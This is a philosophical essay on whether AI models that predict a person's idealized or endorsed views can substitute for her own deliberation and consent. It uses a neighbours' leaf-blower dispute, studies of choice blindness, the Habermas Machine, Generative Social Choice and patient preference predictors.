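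Habermas's discourse ethics offers a standard for groups. A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where anyone can take part and question any claim, and the only pressure is that of the better argument. Habermas required the discussion to actually take place, so anyone who uses his standard to defend simulated citizens has to reject that requirement.

These standards could give different answers about the leaf blower. A fully informed nurse would know what years of broken sleep do to her health, and might want the real nurse to hold out for two o'clock. In a discussion that both neighbours could accept, they might agree on noon, because the man looks after his father on Saturday afternoons. Railton's formula defines what is good for one person, but the neighbours are arguing about what both of them should do. A developer who promises to predict the nurse's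 idealized view therefore has to say which standard they mean.

Whichever they choose, the reply needs four premises:

1. A person could take in all the relevant information and compare the options in the light of it.
2. The view she would then hold matters more than the one she reaches in an actual argument.
3. She would arrive at one definite view.
4. A model can predict it.

### Whether anyone could compare all the options

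Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable because some information comes only with experience. An ideal advisor would have to learn what each of a person's possible lives would be like, but if the advisor lives them one after another, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Someone who has lived in a dozen cities can't find out what village life is like for a woman who has never left her village, because much of her experience comes from not having seen anywhere else.

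A theorist could avoid this by wiping the advisor's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But the advisor would still need a way to reconcile the verdicts formed in each life.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. To judge all her possible lives, a person would have to appreciate each one as the woman living it would, and that may require traits that nobody can combine. A cautious woman, for example, would see a dangerous job very differently from the reckless woman she might have become. Rosati also doubts that the judgments of someone so changed would have any authority for the original person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals about who to be are already part of her motivation, so her informed self would take them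 into account.

A simpler defence is that Sobel's argument assumes an advisor who never makes a mistake, as Gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism* after setting out the argument's steps. People compare jobs, cities and ice creams imperfectly every day, and nobody concludes that such things can't be compared. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a theory that requires less information might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

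This defence seems good enough for most of what simulated people would deliberate about. The nurse can judge whether noon is reasonable without living her neighbour's life, though she needs to know about his father and perhaps to see what a Saturday afternoon with him involves. The objection is much more serious for decisions about what kind of life to lead, such as whether to have children or join a religious order.

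### Why the informed view should count for more

Most philosophers who think that a person's own desires make things good for her appeal to the desires she would have under better conditions. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles them to do so. He used the example of a watch. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a good battery makes the watch more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery could never be wrong, and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, improving someone's state of mind makes sense if there is already a right answer for her to find. Philosophers who hold that her desires create the answer can't justify idealizing in this way.

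The objection is awkward for defenders of simulation. If there is a right answer about when the leaf blower may start, whatever the nurse thinks, then a fair-minded stranger who knew the facts could probably find it, so there is little need to simulate her in particular. If the answer depends on what she wants, defenders have to explain why the wants she forms in an actual conversation aren't the ones that count.

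Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the best answer, despite his earlier attack on full-information accounts. He describes a test of someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case traces of toothpaste spoil the first one. They take these precautions so that she knows what she is choosing between, and her preference still settles which flavour is her favourite. The experimenters needn't believe there is a correct flavour for her to detect. Enoch disputed this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his objection does less damage to philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many defenders of informed desires do just that.

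Sobel's answer justifies correcting the nurse's factual mistakes. If she insists on two o'clock because she thinks that waiting is no trouble for her neighbour, she has misunderstood one of her options, and telling her about the father is like cleaning her palate. His answer gives much less support to making her calmer, kinder or more consistent. Those changes mostly replace the person who is choosing rather than improve her understanding of the options, and we would need a separate argument that the replacement's opinion should count as hers.

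### Why the same facts can lead to different views

Even a short list of facts has to be presented in some form. Velleman's main objection to Brandt is that people's desires depend on how they picture the facts as well as on the facts themselves, and that there is more than one way to picture them vividly. The nurse's neighbour could read that she loses 150 hours of sleep a year, or he could hear about the morning she nearly gave a patient the wrong dose because she hadn't slept. Both might be true and vivid, but the second would probably move him more. Republicans' dislike of the carbon surcharge when it was called a tax is a smaller example of the same effect.

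The order of the facts can matter too. Suppose a resident has no opinion yet about a ban on leaf blowers before noon, so she starts at 0. She will hear one reason for the ban, worth +0.4, and one reason against it, worth −0.4. Like many people, she gives less weight to a reason that goes against her current leaning, and she counts it at half its value.

| What she hears | After the first reason | After the second reason |
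|---|---|---|
| For, then against | +0.4 | +0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 |
| Against, then for | −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 |

She has the same information in both cases, but she supports the ban in one and opposes it in the other. More information doesn't necessarily bring the outcomes closer together. With two reasons of the same size on each side, there are six possible orders. She ends at +0.4 in the three that begin with a reason for the ban and at −0.4 in the three that begin with a reason against it, so the gap between the outcomes has doubled.

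A defender can fairly say that her habit of discounting is a bias, and that idealization is meant to remove biases. Without the discount, she ends at 0 in every order. This answers the example, but it leaves her where she started, with no opinion to report.

Other order effects don't look like mistakes. If the nurse hears about the sick father first, her neighbour's failure to answer her notes may seem like exhaustion. If she dwells on the unanswered notes first, the father may sound like an excuse. She doesn't miscalculate or miss a fact in either case. She interprets each fact in light of the one before it, as people do whenever they try to understand somebody. The nearest thing to a way of preventing this is the memory wipe that Sobel considered in 1994, but it would leave the nurse with two impressions of her neighbour and no rule for combining them.

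So somebody has to choose an order, a way of presenting the facts and a point at which to stop. Knowing all the facts doesn't settle that choice, because every version of the nurse knows them. The developer could ask her which process she prefers, but she has probably never considered it and may have conflicting views. She might trust the opinions she forms slowly and alone, but also suspect that she is too easy on herself when nobody contradicts her. Asking which process she would prefer if she were idealized is circular, since the developer would need to pick an idealization to find out. Her approval of a process after going through it is also weak evidence in its favor, since people who have joined a cult often approve of how they were recruited.

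A process that lies to the nurse or deprives her of sleep is still clearly worse than one that doesn't, and she would almost certainly agree. But many decent processes remain, and when they lead to different views, there is no neutral way to choose among them.

### Whether the idealization includes other people

If real views form partly in argument, the defender has to decide whether the idealized nurse argues with anyone.

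Yudkowsky writes that a model of what humankind would want shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably deal with one another, and he hopes this helps make them nicer. He admits that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though he thinks it is no more so than a single person's wishes. He therefore wants any extrapolation to include a measure of its own uncertainty.

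Including other people means simulating them too. The model of the nurse then depends on a model of her neighbour, whose replies depend on what she has just said. If a system predicts the gist of each remark correctly nine times in ten, given everything said so far, it has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting six in a row right. Some errors won't affect the outcome, but a single one can, such as failing to predict that the neighbour will mention his father.

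It is also unclear which version of the neighbour the nurse should meet. If the developer idealizes him too, he is well informed and considerate, and would have answered her first note. The two would have little to argue about, and the result might not help her work out how to live next to the real one. If the developer leaves him as he is, his rudeness and bad days return, along with most of what the idealization was meant to remove. For a question that affects a whole town, the developer would have to make this decision about every resident.

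The alternative is to leave other people out, as Brandt's treatment does when the patient just contemplates the facts. In the Irish experiment, information alone hardly changed people's views, which is a reason to worry about this approach. A defender can answer that full information would include everything an opponent would have said. The nurse, for example, could learn about the father from a letter.

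Being fully informed would not give the nurse an apology. Suppose she would accept noon if her neighbour apologised in person. Before they talk, she could know only that he hasn't apologised and, at most, that he would if they met. Knowing that someone would apologise may soften a person a little, but rarely as much as the apology itself. If the developer adds the apology to her simulated history, her idealized view rests on something that never happened. If the developer omits it, the model may report that she would refuse noon, even though a ten-minute talk with her neighbour would have changed her mind.

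### What would count as getting it right

A forecast of what the nurse will think on Saturday can be proved wrong that day, but a forecast of her idealized view can't be proved wrong in the same way. If she reads everything, sleeps on it and still rejects the model's verdict, the developer can always say that she needed to reflect for longer. Sobel mentions a common complaint against full-information accounts, that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. A philosopher who only wants to define a person's good can accept this, but a company needs to know the answer before acting on it.

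Small idealizations are easier to test. Here too, researchers could have a model predict in advance what people will answer after a week with a balanced briefing. If the model did well, its predictions about idealizations of roughly that size would deserve some trust. Its success would be much weaker evidence that it could predict what those people would think after years of study. Judging by the simulated reactor panel, present systems may well fail even the smaller test.

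### Answers to the problem of many paths

A defender can accept that different processes lead to different views and rely only on conclusions that nearly all the processes produce. For example, the resident with no opinion on the ban might hear three reasons for it and one against, each of the same size as before. If she hears the reason against first, she ends at +0.4. In each of the other three orders, she ends at +1.0. The strength of her support depends on the order, but she supports the ban every time, and a model could predict that support with some confidence.

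Yudkowsky would require much weaker evidence for an extrapolated wish to prevent something than to make something happen. His example is a distant future self who, with 80% probability, values cheesecake enormously for reasons that nobody today could follow. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, a model of the nurse might be reliable enough for her agent to rule out seven o'clock, but not to choose between noon and one.

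But simulated paths can agree because of the simulator, as seems to have happened when the Korean agents drifted towards their model's default answer. A developer who took that answer for the citizens' considered judgment would have measured the model rather than the citizens. Running several different models would help to expose such defaults, though not completely, since the models that judged arguments from ChangeMyView agreed with one another more than with the people they were simulating.

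Another answer is to report the whole spread of outcomes. With two reasons on each side, the resident's average final position is 0, although no order leads there. Reporting that half the orders end in support and half in opposition is much more informative. It still involves a choice, because counting the six orders equally assumes that they are equally reasonable or equally likely. But a divided result need not be a problem for the defender. A reader of Gwern's outline remarks that a good definition of baldness leaves some heads undecided, and suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may not be comparable.

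A wide spread also suggests that the AI should wait. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, Yudkowsky would have it leave the options open. He doubts that there is a single moral theory for us to discover, and expects that people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". A model that followed his advice would leave such questions to the person. These are often the same questions on which people construct their views as they deliberate, so accepting this reply means conceding most of the argument against static models.

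The most practical answer is to use the prediction as advice. The nurse's model could produce a message such as "You would probably accept noon if you knew that he looks after his father on Saturday afternoons." She can check whether this is true and decide whether it matters to her. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes past the point where that person would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky makes an exception for a wish powerful enough to kill Fred, which he wouldn't grant however firmly Fred insisted.

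One risk of advice is that the nurse may agree to noon because a model predicted that a wiser version of herself would, which is a poor reason if the prediction is wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by showing her the new fact first and the prediction only after she has made up her mind. Either way, the model no longer decides for her.

### Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

Even if all four premises held, the neighbour would have a prediction that the nurse would agree to noon under ideal conditions, and he might want to hold her to it. Political philosophers have argued about a similar move in Rawls's thought experiment, where principles of justice come from an imaginary agreement.

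Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew what it was worth, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that offer on Monday.

That example is weaker against idealized views than it looks, because Dworkin would have accepted the offer only out of ignorance, and an idealization removes ignorance. His other example doesn't depend on ignorance. A card player might have agreed to a certain rule if someone had proposed it before the game. It doesn't follow that the other players can enforce the rule against him halfway through. Any good reasons he would have had for agreeing may also be good reasons to apply the rule, but then those reasons justify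 applying it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing.

Murphy notices that full-information accounts face a difficulty similar to one raised against Rawls. Critics of Rawls ask why the decisions of imaginary contractors should bind real people, and one can also ask why the wishes of an imaginary, better-informed self should settle anything for the actual person.

Rawls used the imaginary agreement to work out which principles are fair, without claiming that anyone had promised anything. He thought it should interest us because we accept the conditions he built into it, or could come to accept them on reflection. A prediction of the nurse's idealized view could serve a similar purpose. If she and her neighbour would both settle on noon once they understood each other's lives, that is decent evidence that noon is fair, and he may say so. He would then be arguing with her about fairness, and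 she could answer him, but he couldn't accuse her of going back on her word.

A bolder defence starts from cases in which hypothetical consent seems to matter in its own right. Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims partly because the patients would agree if anyone could ask them, and they should hold back if they know a particular patient would refuse. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), Enoch defends this use of hypothetical consent by distinguishing two things that people value as autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Acting on the decision a patient would have made can serve non-alienation even though she never made it.

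When a patient can't speak, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found in their review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. A model that predicted more accurately, and that the relatives could question, might bring the decision closer to what the patient cared about.

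But Enoch's distinction also shows why these cases don't extend to the nurse. An unconscious patient can't exercise sovereignty, so acting on a good prediction takes away nothing she could have used. The same might be true of the nurse if a storm brought down a tree across both gardens while she was on shift and unreachable, and her neighbour paid someone to clear it because she would obviously have agreed. It isn't true of a dispute that can wait until she wakes up. Similarly, a surgeon who could ask the patient but relies on a prediction instead is operating without consent, even if the patient would have said yes.

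## The reply that the person can endorse the result

A defender of simulated people can grant that a prediction is not consent but argue that consent is easy to get. The two models negotiate while the nurse is on shift, and she reads the terms when she comes home and presses "accept". The defender would say that the deal is then hers, however the model arrived at it, and that she could have refused if the model had misjudged her.

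This reply has a clear advantage over the appeal to an idealized view, because the real nurse can reject the result. How much her acceptance achieves depends on when she gives it and what she knows at the time.

### Mandate, ratification and standing policy

A mandate is approval given beforehand. If the nurse tells her agent to accept noon or anything later, and it accepts noon, she has conceded noon just as she would have through an envoy. This answers the claim about standing where commitment is concerned, but not the predictive claim, because she has to set the limits before hearing from her neighbour.

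Ratification means accepting something after it has been done in one's name. Judging a definite proposal is easier for the nurse than writing instructions for every case, and it gives her a chance to catch a bad prediction. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), ratifying an unauthorised deal has the same effect as authorising it from the start, unless the person didn't know the material facts. If the nurse's phone shows the noon start but not that she will pay half the price of a new leaf blower, pressing "accept" shouldn't commit her to paying.

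She can also ratify a deal without endorsing it, perhaps because she is sick of the quarrel, and then the model hasn't captured her view.

Under a standing policy, the nurse promises to be bound by whatever the model predicts she would agree to. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a system of roughly this kind for a food charity. Donors, volunteers and others judged sample cases, and models fitted to their judgments were then used to vote on where each new donation should go. Such a policy commits the nurse without requiring her to know what she wants in each case, but the result depends entirely on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model predicts that she would have accepted ten o'clock, and she says she wouldn't have. If her word settles the matter, she isn't bound until she has seen the result, and the policy only sets a deadline for her to ratify it. Otherwise,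 a wrong prediction can bind her, and someone else has to judge what she would have said.

That may still be a sensible arrangement for small, frequent decisions. Letting the model decide without asking saves her time whenever:

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

If the model is right 95% of the time about whether a courier may leave her parcels next door, and fixing a mistake takes her 20 minutes, then not asking her wastes an average of one minute of her time per parcel. That is less of a burden than a phone call that wakes her after a night shift. A wrong answer about the leaf blower could disrupt her sleep for months, so even a 1% chance of a mistake would justify asking.

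### What people accepted in Generative Social Choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out to condense many people's opinions into a few statements, so that every sizeable group would find one that expressed its view. A later version of their paper reports a trial on abortion policy in August 2024, which went as follows:

1. A hundred Americans wrote about their views and rated five sample statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured those views.
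2. The system grouped people with similar opinions, and the language model GPT-4o drafted statements for the groups.
3. GPT-4o predicted how each person would rate each draft, and the system kept the draft that 20 people were likely to rate most highly.
4. The system set those 20 people aside and repeated the process with the rest until it had five statements.

The original 100 people never saw the statements. Fish and colleagues recruited another 100 Americans, whose views no model had predicted, and had them rate the statements. They used these ratings to match each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. Fifty-four people said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", which gives the paper's main figure of 84%.

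That figure shows that five statements covered most of the range of opinion in the new sample. Lazar and Manuali present it as a check on the system's predictions of people's preferences, but it can't be one, because the system made no predictions about the people who gave the ratings. Nobody in the trial ratified a decision that a model had made for them.

A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked for five statements at once, and 78 of the 100 new participants rated the statement matched to them "excellently" or better. Fish and colleagues also use a stricter test of fairness, which a set of statements fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at a certain level, such as "exceptionally", and all rate their assigned statement lower. The largest group that preferred another statement in this way had five people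 for the researchers' own set and nine for the simpler method's set.

A separate test on the original 100 people is better evidence about individuals. The researchers hid each person's rating of one sample statement and had GPT-4o predict it from that person's other answers. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model identified the one who liked it more 83% of the time. But views on abortion are unusually stable, and the participants gave all their answers in one survey without hearing from anyone who disagreed.

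For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose giving participants real alternatives when they ratify the result. Participants would vote on the system's statements alongside statements written by other participants. They would adopt the system's set only if no participant's statement revealed a large group that the set had neglected.

### Who deliberated in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind developed, does return its output to the people it models. It is easy to mistake for a system in which simulated citizens deliberate, but Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a mediator for real ones. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each:

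| Step | Who carried it out |
|---|---|
| Write an opinion in private | Participants |
| Draft many possible group statements | Language model |
| Select the drafts to show | Model that predicts each participant's ranking |
| Rank those drafts to choose a winner | Participants |
| Criticise the winner in private | Participants |
| Write and select revised drafts | The same models |
| Rank the revised drafts to choose a winner | Participants |
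| Choose between the first winner and the revised one | Participants |

The system simulates people only to decide which drafts they will see. If its predictions are poor, the participants get worse drafts, but no prediction counts as anyone's final vote. Jarrett and colleagues went further in their experiment with digital representatives, where a model wrote the criticisms that participants write themselves in this system.

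Those criticisms improved the result. In one experiment, 245 people criticised the first statement and then ranked revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. They preferred that version's statements. What people wrote after seeing a draft therefore contained useful information that the system hadn't inferred from their opinions. The revised statements also gave more weight to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

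In two-thirds of rounds, participants preferred the final group statement to their own original opinion as an expression of their current view, although they reported moving closer to the group in only 30% of rounds. A polished paragraph may express a person's view better than something they wrote in five minutes, or people may be easily satisfied. Tessler and colleagues add that someone may endorse a group statement as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it.

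Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this shouldn't count as deliberation because the participants never deal with one another. He points out that the researchers measured agreement but not trust, empathy or mutual respect. The system might find wording that everyone can accept without resolving the underlying disagreement, which would make it a "consensus machine". He also suggests that people may examine a machine's statements less critically if they think it is neutral.

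Sætra is right about what the study measured, and Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may miss the chance to build relationships. They found that groups moved towards agreement after using the system, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not. But no group simply talked, so the study doesn't show how the system compares with ordinary conversation. Sætra's worry about uncritical acceptance is partly justified, though these participants criticised the drafts and their criticism changed them. His main objection concerns the encounter between people, which the system does not provide, although the participants still wrote the opinions and made the final choice themselves.

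### Accepting answers they never gave

A person's endorsement works as a check on a model only if people can recognise their own views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They had 160 people in a park rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). When the participants turned back to the first page to explain their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come away, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

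Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, usually assuming that they had misread the question, and 69% accepted at least one. Three judges read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing the original answers, and they unanimously found that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer. Having a strong opinion helped only partly, since participants missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

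During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered about seven of each participant's 12 policy answers on average, so that the total placed the participant in the opposing political camp (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a false total as their own. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false result. In a group whose answers the researchers didn't alter, voting intentions moved less than two points towards the true result.

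The effect on votes may not be general. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar manipulation on 56 people in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. They missed 60% of the altered answers they had to explain, but none of them switched candidates. About 3,100 people completed an online version. They let 55% of the altered answers stand, and again the manipulation had no clear effect on voting intentions. They were also less confident in the altered answers, including those they let stand, so a person who accepts an answer may still have doubts. However, the American experiments in *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily.

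These results make acceptance weak evidence that a person already held a view. Suppose that people accept 98% of answers that are theirs (an invented figure) and, as in the park, about 53% of answers that state the opposite. Suppose also that a model is equally likely to be right or wrong about the nurse. If she accepts its answer, the chance that it was right rises from 50% to only 65% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.53)). If she rejects it, that chance falls to about 4% (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.47)), so her refusal would be much stronger evidence than her acceptance. However, the people in the park believed they were looking at their own answers, while the nurse knows that a model wrote hers and may read it more carefully.

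Accepting a result can also produce the view that the acceptance seems to confirm. Hall and colleagues suggest that the reversed opinions might have lasted if the researchers had not told participants about the trick. Similarly, the nurse may come to believe that noon is fair if she accepts it and then explains to her sister why it is fair. Her view would then match the deal because the model had influenced it, not because the model had predicted it.

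A defender can reply that this also threatens ordinary consent. The people who missed the reversals also sign leases, vote and agree to operations. If the nurse's acceptance is worthless when a model wrote the terms, it seems equally worthless when a lawyer did. Hall and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they don't want to conclude that half of Swedes have no real opinions on the most prominent moral issues, or that ordinary attitude surveys are meaningless.

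The reply is right that endorsing a result can commit a person to it. A tenant who signs a lease is bound by it even if she had no opinion of the flat until the agent showed it to her that morning, because consent doesn't require a prior view. Choice blindness is therefore a weak objection to ratification as a way of taking on an obligation, but a much stronger one to the claim that the nurse's acceptance proves the model had correctly predicted what she already thought.

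The experiments also depended on deception, and the law often lets people out of agreements they were tricked into. A screen that reads "This is your view" is uncomfortably similar to the altered questionnaire, so "This is a proposal" would be more honest wording.

### Testing how easily people say yes

Developers could measure how much of people's acceptance comes from the model's knowledge of them. Suppose each of 200 people has a model that predicts their view on a planning dispute and writes it as a statement. Half of them, chosen at random, see the statement written for them, and the other half see one written for somebody else. Nobody knows which kind they have. If 84% accept the statement written for them and 70% accept one written for somebody else, only 14 points reflect fit to the person. Bland wording, politeness or haste could account for the rest.

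Even the 14-point difference is uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is between 11 and 12 points, so the real difference could be as small as two or three. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about four points. Part of the difference could also come from general traits such as age and party. If 80% of people accept a statement predicted for someone who shares those traits, information specific to the individual adds only four points.

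The nurse's acceptance would mean more if her phone showed her rival outcomes, such as noon, two o'clock, or nine o'clock with a soundproofed bedroom window, without marking which one her model chose. Each should come with the reasons for and against it, including her neighbour's reasons in his own words. She also needs time to think, and probably a chance to answer again a few days later.

She must be able to refuse without penalty. If pressing "decline" leads to an evening of argument, or tells the whole street that she blocked the deal, she has a reason to accept regardless of what she thinks of the terms. Silence should also count as refusal. The system could occasionally include a proposal that the model predicts she will reject, provided it warns her at the start that it will do this. If she accepts those proposals too, her other acceptances are weak evidence that she endorses the terms.

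All this takes time. If an agent makes forty agreements overnight and each deserves ten minutes, ratifying them properly would take nearly seven hours.

### Patients who can't answer

Some patients can't endorse a result before their doctors have to act. Doctors then usually turn to relatives, who correctly predicted what patients would want 68% of the time in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues. Starke and Jox (2024) note in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that this research relied on hypothetical cases, so relatives may do better or worse when the illness is real.

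Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, which would use data about similar patients to estimate what a patient would want. Ten years later, Brian Earp and his colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model fine-tuned on text written by or about the patient. They argued that it could respect the patient's autonomy better than the existing alternatives. Starke and Jox replied that nobody had yet tested any preference predictor.

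Starke and Jox worry that such a model could sound like the patient but give the answer that was most common in its original training data. The family would trust it because it used her favourite phrases, even if she had wanted the opposite. They also point out that language models sometimes take contradictory positions depending on how someone words the question. Doctors would not rely on a patient's brother who was both for and against life support. Both faults are technical, and better models might reduce them.

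Their main objection would apply even to an accurate model. Respecting a patient's autonomy, they argue, means understanding and applying her own reasons, and only another autonomous person can fully do that. A prediction could be right by chance. But a patient might care more about getting the treatment she would want than about who works it out. While she is well, she could sign a direction for doctors to follow the prediction if her brother disagrees with it. Such a standing policy is more reasonable here than in the nurse's case, because the alternative is usually someone else's guess. Doctors who followed it would be carrying out her own decision, though she would need good evidence that the predictor was accurate before signing.

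A hospital could instead let relatives decide with the predictor's advice. Starke and Jox doubt that this would help, because relatives could hardly overrule a machine with a better record than their own, so its prediction would determine the decision in practice. They offer no evidence for this, and a son may have information that the model lacks, such as what his mother said in the ambulance. But relatives would still feel pressure to defer, especially since nobody can find out afterwards whether the patient wanted life support ended. Developers could test the predictor on people who are well enough to answer, although healthy people may judge an illness differently once they have it.

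Starke and Jox would rather expand advance care planning, in which patients discuss their wishes with relatives and doctors while they still can. They cite evidence that this planning makes surrogates more accurate. It also lets patients work out their wishes in conversation.

Earp and his colleagues describe their predictor as a kind of "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that such labels mislead. In engineering, a digital twin continuously receives data from the machine it copies, whereas a language model trained on a patient's old emails is static.

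Annoni and colleagues consider three standards a model might have to meet for the label to apply. The weakest requires only that it produce what the person would plausibly say. The second also requires it to have access to the memories and experiences behind her answers and to act as one coherent agent in every part of life. The third adds conscious experience like hers. They argue that current systems don't meet even the weakest standard.

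For the weakest standard, Annoni and colleagues think the ideal test is whether the person recognises the output as something she could have said and would endorse. They accept that this can be unreliable, because people differ in what they will accept as theirs, and that it is impossible once the person has died. The choice-blindness experiments are another reason to doubt it. Annoni and colleagues therefore suggest a test in which people who know the person try to tell her answers from the model's. They cite an experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which his readers could largely tell the two apart, but experts on Dennett picked his real answer out of five only about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Such a test is also weak evidence about medical decisions, because a model could write like Dennett and still be wrong about which treatment he would choose.

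A predictor that was right more often than relatives could help them even if it had a bad label, but the label could affect how they use it. A son who hears that his mother's digital twin has refused surgery will probably defer more than one who hears that a program has estimated her wishes from old emails.

### When the person can answer

A model that predicts a patient's choices better than relatives do is useful in a hospital because the patient can't speak. But anyone can ask the nurse whether she accepts noon, and her answer is the acceptance, so even a perfectly accurate model can't be a better source of it. Doctors also stop relying on a surrogate when a patient recovers the ability to decide, even if the surrogate has already answered.

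Some cases fall in between. A patient may be lucid only in the mornings, or the nurse may be unreachable on the ward when her neighbour needs a reply. It is then usually best to act on the prediction in a way that the person can reverse. The nurse's agent could agree that the blower stays off this Saturday and leave the rest until she wakes up.

Whether ratification makes the model an adequate stand-in for the nurse depends on how much she does before she accepts. Suppose she reads the terms in ten seconds and presses "accept". If the terms were clear, the agreement binds her, and the model has done the job of a negotiator whose client signs the deal. But she may have accepted a view she didn't hold, nobody has persuaded her of anything, and she still hasn't dealt with her neighbour.

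Suppose instead that she compares the alternatives, learns about his father, thinks for a day and replies that she will accept noon if he comes round and explains why he ignored her notes. Her acceptance now means much more, because she has considered his reasons and changed the terms herself. Ratifying the result this way can make it hers, but it does so by bringing her back into the deliberation. The models are then passing messages and drafting proposals, much as the Habermas Machine does. She may still save time, since she starts from a workable draft instead of another angry note.

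She can stay out entirely only if she has adopted a standing policy or given her agent a mandate. That is a reasonable choice for parcels, but with the leaf blower she would have to make it before she knew why her neighbour starts at seven.
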